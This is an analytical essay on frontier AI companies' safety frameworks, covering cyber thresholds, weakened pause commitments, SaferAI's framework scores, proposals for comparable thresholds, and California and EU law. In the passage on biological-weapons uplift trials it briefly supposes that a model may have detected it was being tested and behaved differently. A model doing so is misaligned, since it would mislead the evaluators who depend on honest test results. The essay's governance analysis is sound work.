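In February 2026 the Forum applied the components to a single domain for the first time, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. The paper finds that members' thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders do not yet know about, as a major warning sign.

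The members agree more on which risks to worry about than on how much risk is too much. Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale", which leaves both terms open to interpretation. Amazon considers whether a model gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker rather than a novice. The Frontier Model Forum admits that such terms leave developers to judge for themselves and make companies hard to compare. It also points out that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled and well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm.

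### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

The three members that had no framework when the brief came out published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. The table draws on the Forum's June 2025 and February 2026 reports.

| | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of cyber threshold | Capability | Outcome | Capability, in tiers |
| Example | Helps a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Takes over a well-protected corporate network automatically | At the "low" tier, gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan an attack |
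| Test after safeguards | Do they "appropriately mitigate" the risks? | Is the risk moderate, high or critical for this form of release? | Do they "effectively reduce potential harms"? |
| Baseline | Public research and existing tools | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |

All three companies therefore have the brief's first four components in some form, since they identify risks, set thresholds, assess models against those thresholds and check the safeguards. Meta's framework matches the brief least closely. It has no autonomy domain, and its cyber outcomes include large-scale fraud and scams, which go beyond the brief. Meta also considers whether it will keep a model closed, release it to a few users or publish the weights, which is context that capability thresholds leave out. The Forum has published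 no comparable survey of governance.

The last row, where all three companies chose a marginal baseline, matters most for what came next. Meta's baseline explicitly includes other frontier models, so when a competitor releases a dangerous model, fewer of the outcomes that Meta's model enables are "net new". Meta therefore doesn't need a special clause to relax its safeguards in response.

### What became of the pause commitment

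In the brief, the Forum called the commitment to restrict dangerous models a key requirement of the Seoul Commitments. By June 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had made their safeguards depend in some way on what competitors did.

**Google** went furthest. In version 2.0 of its framework, as quoted by the Forum, the company says its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google can also lower its security level for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones that have caused no demonstrable severe harm. Its stated reason is that the social value of some mitigations "is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". This is most convincing for security, since a thief who can't steal one company's weights may steal a competitor's, and less convincing as a condition on the whole framework.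 Google had less to give up than the other two companies, because its 2024 framework already allowed "additional protocols" in place of a pause.

**OpenAI** replaced the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for minimising them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories where the beta had four. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These are the tightest conditions of the three, although OpenAI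 itself decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI still relied on this framework in May 2026, when it called it "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It was then publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document has sections on responsibility for risk management, input from external experts and the approval of updates, which the Forum had treated as optional or "as appropriate" in its brief.

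On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the upper end of its scale, in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, so the disclosure was much prompter than the Forum's brief recommends. Under the 2023 beta, a critical rating that remained after mitigation would have ruled out further development.

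**Anthropic** changed its framework the most. In March 2025 it had already dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. The company said capability thresholds did not come in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. By then it could also reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It promised that in that case it would remain more cautious than the competitor and press for regulation.

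On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite. The new policy separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

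What remains is a set of conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it can.

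Neither promise applies if Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. The pathogen model would not trigger either promise, because helping a novice make a known weapon falls far short of "highly capable". For that risk, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections at least as strong as they are now.

Anthropic kept part of its fixed baseline. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is still defined against a hypothetical world with access only to the best models of 2023, so a competitor's release doesn't make an Anthropic model count as less dangerous. Competitors' behaviour does, however, affect whether Anthropic has promised to stop.

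GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that the rewrite dropped Anthropic's pause commitment but did not lower any existing mitigation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety efforts, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

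The critics are right that Anthropic weakened its promise. In October 2024 it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and that promise is now conditional. Its current policy also falls short of the commitment to pause in the brief's summary table, which makes no exception for what competitors do. But the policy is stronger on governance than anything the Forum has recommended. It requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, show unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and, in some cases, let external reviewers publish their disagreements.

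In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it did so in November, delaying training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down, but that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

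Other reports describe the delay differently. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents it as a delayed release, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that only delays a release can keep training and using the model internally.

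The delay is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise to do so. It may have hurt Anthropic commercially, although Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But Anthropic chose when to start, and it will extend the delay only if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January.

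## How researchers and lawmakers used and tested the same ideas

People who mention the brief mostly use it as a reference for what a safety framework normally contains. It doesn't appear to have attracted press coverage or a critique of its own. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks, lists it as a resource next to METR's own *Common Elements* and an article on the frameworks' shortcomings. The index links to twelve published frameworks and names six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that agreed to the Seoul Commitments but had not published one.

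### What the citations show

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites the brief to support the point that frameworks use capabilities as a proxy for risk. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, cite the brief to support the claim that frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in terminology and implementation. The brief supports the claim about shared structure, but the claim about differences is closer to what the Forum wrote in April 2025, when it introduced its technical reports.

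SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, makes a similar mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) credits the brief with a phrase about preparing for risks "that have not yet emerged", but the phrase comes from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomy. Neither error matters much, but they suggest that some researchers treat the brief as shorthand for all of the Forum's work on frameworks, so a count of citations would overstate its influence. SaferAI classes the brief as a description of frameworks rather than an evaluation, which seems right.

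The five-part structure is also weak evidence of the brief's influence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divided frameworks into risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance two months before the brief came out. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's survey of current thinking, used three areas, with identification and assessment combined. The brief differs mainly in making thresholds a separate component, and international risk management standards have an equivalent called risk criteria. These lists all draw on the same few company policies and on much older ideas about managing risk, so they would probably look alike even if the Forum had published nothing.

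### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and later revised it. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, giving a firm promise more than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

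| Dimension | Median | Best existing practice on every criterion | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment (mitigation) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is largest in governance, the component with the softest wording in the brief. Google DeepMind (12%) and Meta (15%) both scored below the median on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow risk officers, board committees and internal audits from banking or nuclear power but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, by contrast, the methods may not exist yet. This supports the view that scientific uncertainty does not justify leaving governance vague.

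The six companies that belonged to the Forum when it published the brief average 24% overall, compared with 14% for the other six. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had frameworks before the brief, so it would be a mistake to credit the Forum with it. The other four members average 19%.

Many of the low scores come from discretionary wording. No company scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development when its safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Senior management usually makes the final decisions. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for all of them, including whether to accept residual risk, although the board can reverse them.

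Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, is even less clear. SaferAI's example of a proper one is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No framework combines severity and probability like this. xAI gives a severity for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. If skilled testers beat the pathogen model's filters after a few days, an outsider could not tell from any of these documents whether the company should release the model.

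Independent oversight is rare as well:

- Only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail.
- Only OpenAI and Naver clearly give a board-level committee a role in overseeing safety decisions.
- Seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audit.
- No company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

A framework could have all of these gaps and still follow the brief, which allows "appropriate action" in place of a pause, allows thresholds without probabilities, and recommends oversight only "as appropriate". The brief also doesn't recommend searching for unknown risks, and nine of the twelve companies scored zero on that. But there is no evidence that the brief caused the gaps. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, and although its successor lacks one, nothing in the brief advised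 dropping it. The brief does call for a rationale for each threshold, but Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks often leave the rationale implicit, so in this respect companies do less than the Forum recommended.

SaferAI also found that some promises had become weaker without explanation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Its threshold for automated AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates". Either change might have had a good reason, but readers have no way to find out. Anthropic, in contrast, published long explanations when it gave up its unilateral pause commitment.

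### How much weight the scores can bear

The study scores companies' published documents without checking whether the companies follow them. A careless company can therefore score well by promising a lot, while a careful one that publishes little will score badly. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits). The criteria also give credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company would still earn points for a capability threshold set far too high.

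The ranking is fairly fragile. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, so they don't reflect the removal of the pause commitment or the new role for external reviewers. The findings on individual criteria are more useful, because SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

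One could also object to grading AI companies by aviation standards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation safety deals mainly with unintentional failures, whereas AI developers also have to anticipate deliberate misuse of a general-purpose tool. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree. The standards they examined predate frontier AI, and ISO, the international standards body, reviews its standards only every five years. Some AI safety frameworks also cover incident reporting and outside testing of models, which general risk standards rarely do.

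But these differences don't explain why a company would fail to name who is responsible for risk or give that person enough resources. Existing standards require both, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most frameworks are unclear about resources or don't mention them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that new safety practices often don't align with established risk management and may undermine it.

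### Making thresholds comparable

Pistillo had proposed a way to make thresholds less vague. Companies would break each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs to have it. They would then test for the same skills and could respond before a model had all of them. A body such as ISO would eventually turn the list of these skills into a standard. Since that usually takes about three years, Pistillo suggested that the Forum begin by building a preliminary consensus among developers.

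Pistillo acknowledges the main objection, that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write such a list and that it would soon be out of date. He proposes starting with whatever experts already agree on. The Forum's "bottleneck assessment", published three months later, uses a similar idea, since it tests for a skill that most attackers lack. But it is a method for a company's own tests and does not give companies a common scale.

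In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's "high" threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result, so a model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy, although it continued to run the tests. That left Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, without a threshold in one of the two domains that the brief says every framework should cover.

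Anterola and colleagues propose to translate misuse thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (*N*), the chance that each succeeds (*P*) and the average harm from a success (*h*):

*E = N × P × h*

In the paper's illustration, 80 million attempts at password theft, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success give $80 billion of harm a year. A model that raised the success rate to 11% would add $8 billion. The method then adjusts for how the company releases the model, with a lower multiplier for vetted users and potentially a higher one for weights that anyone can download. That would supply context that capability thresholds leave out. However, the inputs are weak because most are illustrative, and the estimate of global cybercrime behind them, $500 billion a year, has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

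The method does not yet work for biological weapons, so there is still no common threshold for the pathogen model. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to check an estimate against. There is also no test that is hard enough for current models, is accepted across companies and covers every step from first idea to release. Models already score about 52% on a practical virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, but the test covers only part of the task. In Anthropic's trials, help from one model raised the quality of participants' plans by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's twofold warning level. The next model seemed slightly less helpful, but this might be noise, or the model might have detected that it was being tested.

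Anterola and colleagues get further with automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold involves progress at twice the normal rate, judged over a year, and OpenAI's involves five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, the two imply the same amount of extra progress:

- Twice the normal rate for 12 months gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress.
- Five times the normal rate for three months gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of extra progress.

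Anterola and colleagues suggest the second as a minimum for all three companies, and tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in the previous 134 days, while an earlier 16-point gain had taken 357 days. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of five times. This put Anthropic 223 days ahead of trend, compared with the year that both thresholds imply. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only past progress and can't show whether AI caused the acceleration. Outsiders can calculate it, though, unlike most thresholds in the frameworks.

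### From promises to law

Two laws now rely on safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

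| | The brief | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Pause commitment mentions only public deployment | Duties attach to models on the EU market, so purely internal use is less clearly covered | Framework must cover internal use; developers send the state regular summaries of the risks |
| Incident reporting | Not mentioned | Serious incidents go to the AI Office | Critical safety incidents go to the state within 15 days |
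| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

California's rule on internal use closes one of the brief's largest gaps. A company that kept the pathogen model for its own researchers would still have to manage the risk and report on it. Incident reporting rules are also becoming stricter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum has since published a separate brief on incident reporting, which warns that rules that confuse it with information sharing can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

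The laws also set a lower threshold for catastrophe than most companies do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An attack with the pathogen model that killed 60 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that keeps training a dangerous model takes much less legal risk if it promised "appropriate action" than if it promised to stop, so the law gives companies a reason to prefer the brief's softer wording. The European approach has less of this problem because the criteria come from outside the company. A draft of the Code that Pistillo discusses also called for estimates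 of when risks would arise and for risk tiers that outsiders could compare across companies, neither of which the brief recommends.

There is no evidence that lawmakers in either place relied on the brief. They could have taken the same ideas from the Seoul Commitments and the companies' own frameworks, which were public. The Forum may have more influence over how companies comply. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum's reports are an obvious source of these, although the law doesn't mention the Forum.

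Some companies now have both a compliance framework and a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If regulators treat only the compliance document as the company's framework, the company may face no penalty for breaking promises that appear only in the voluntary one.
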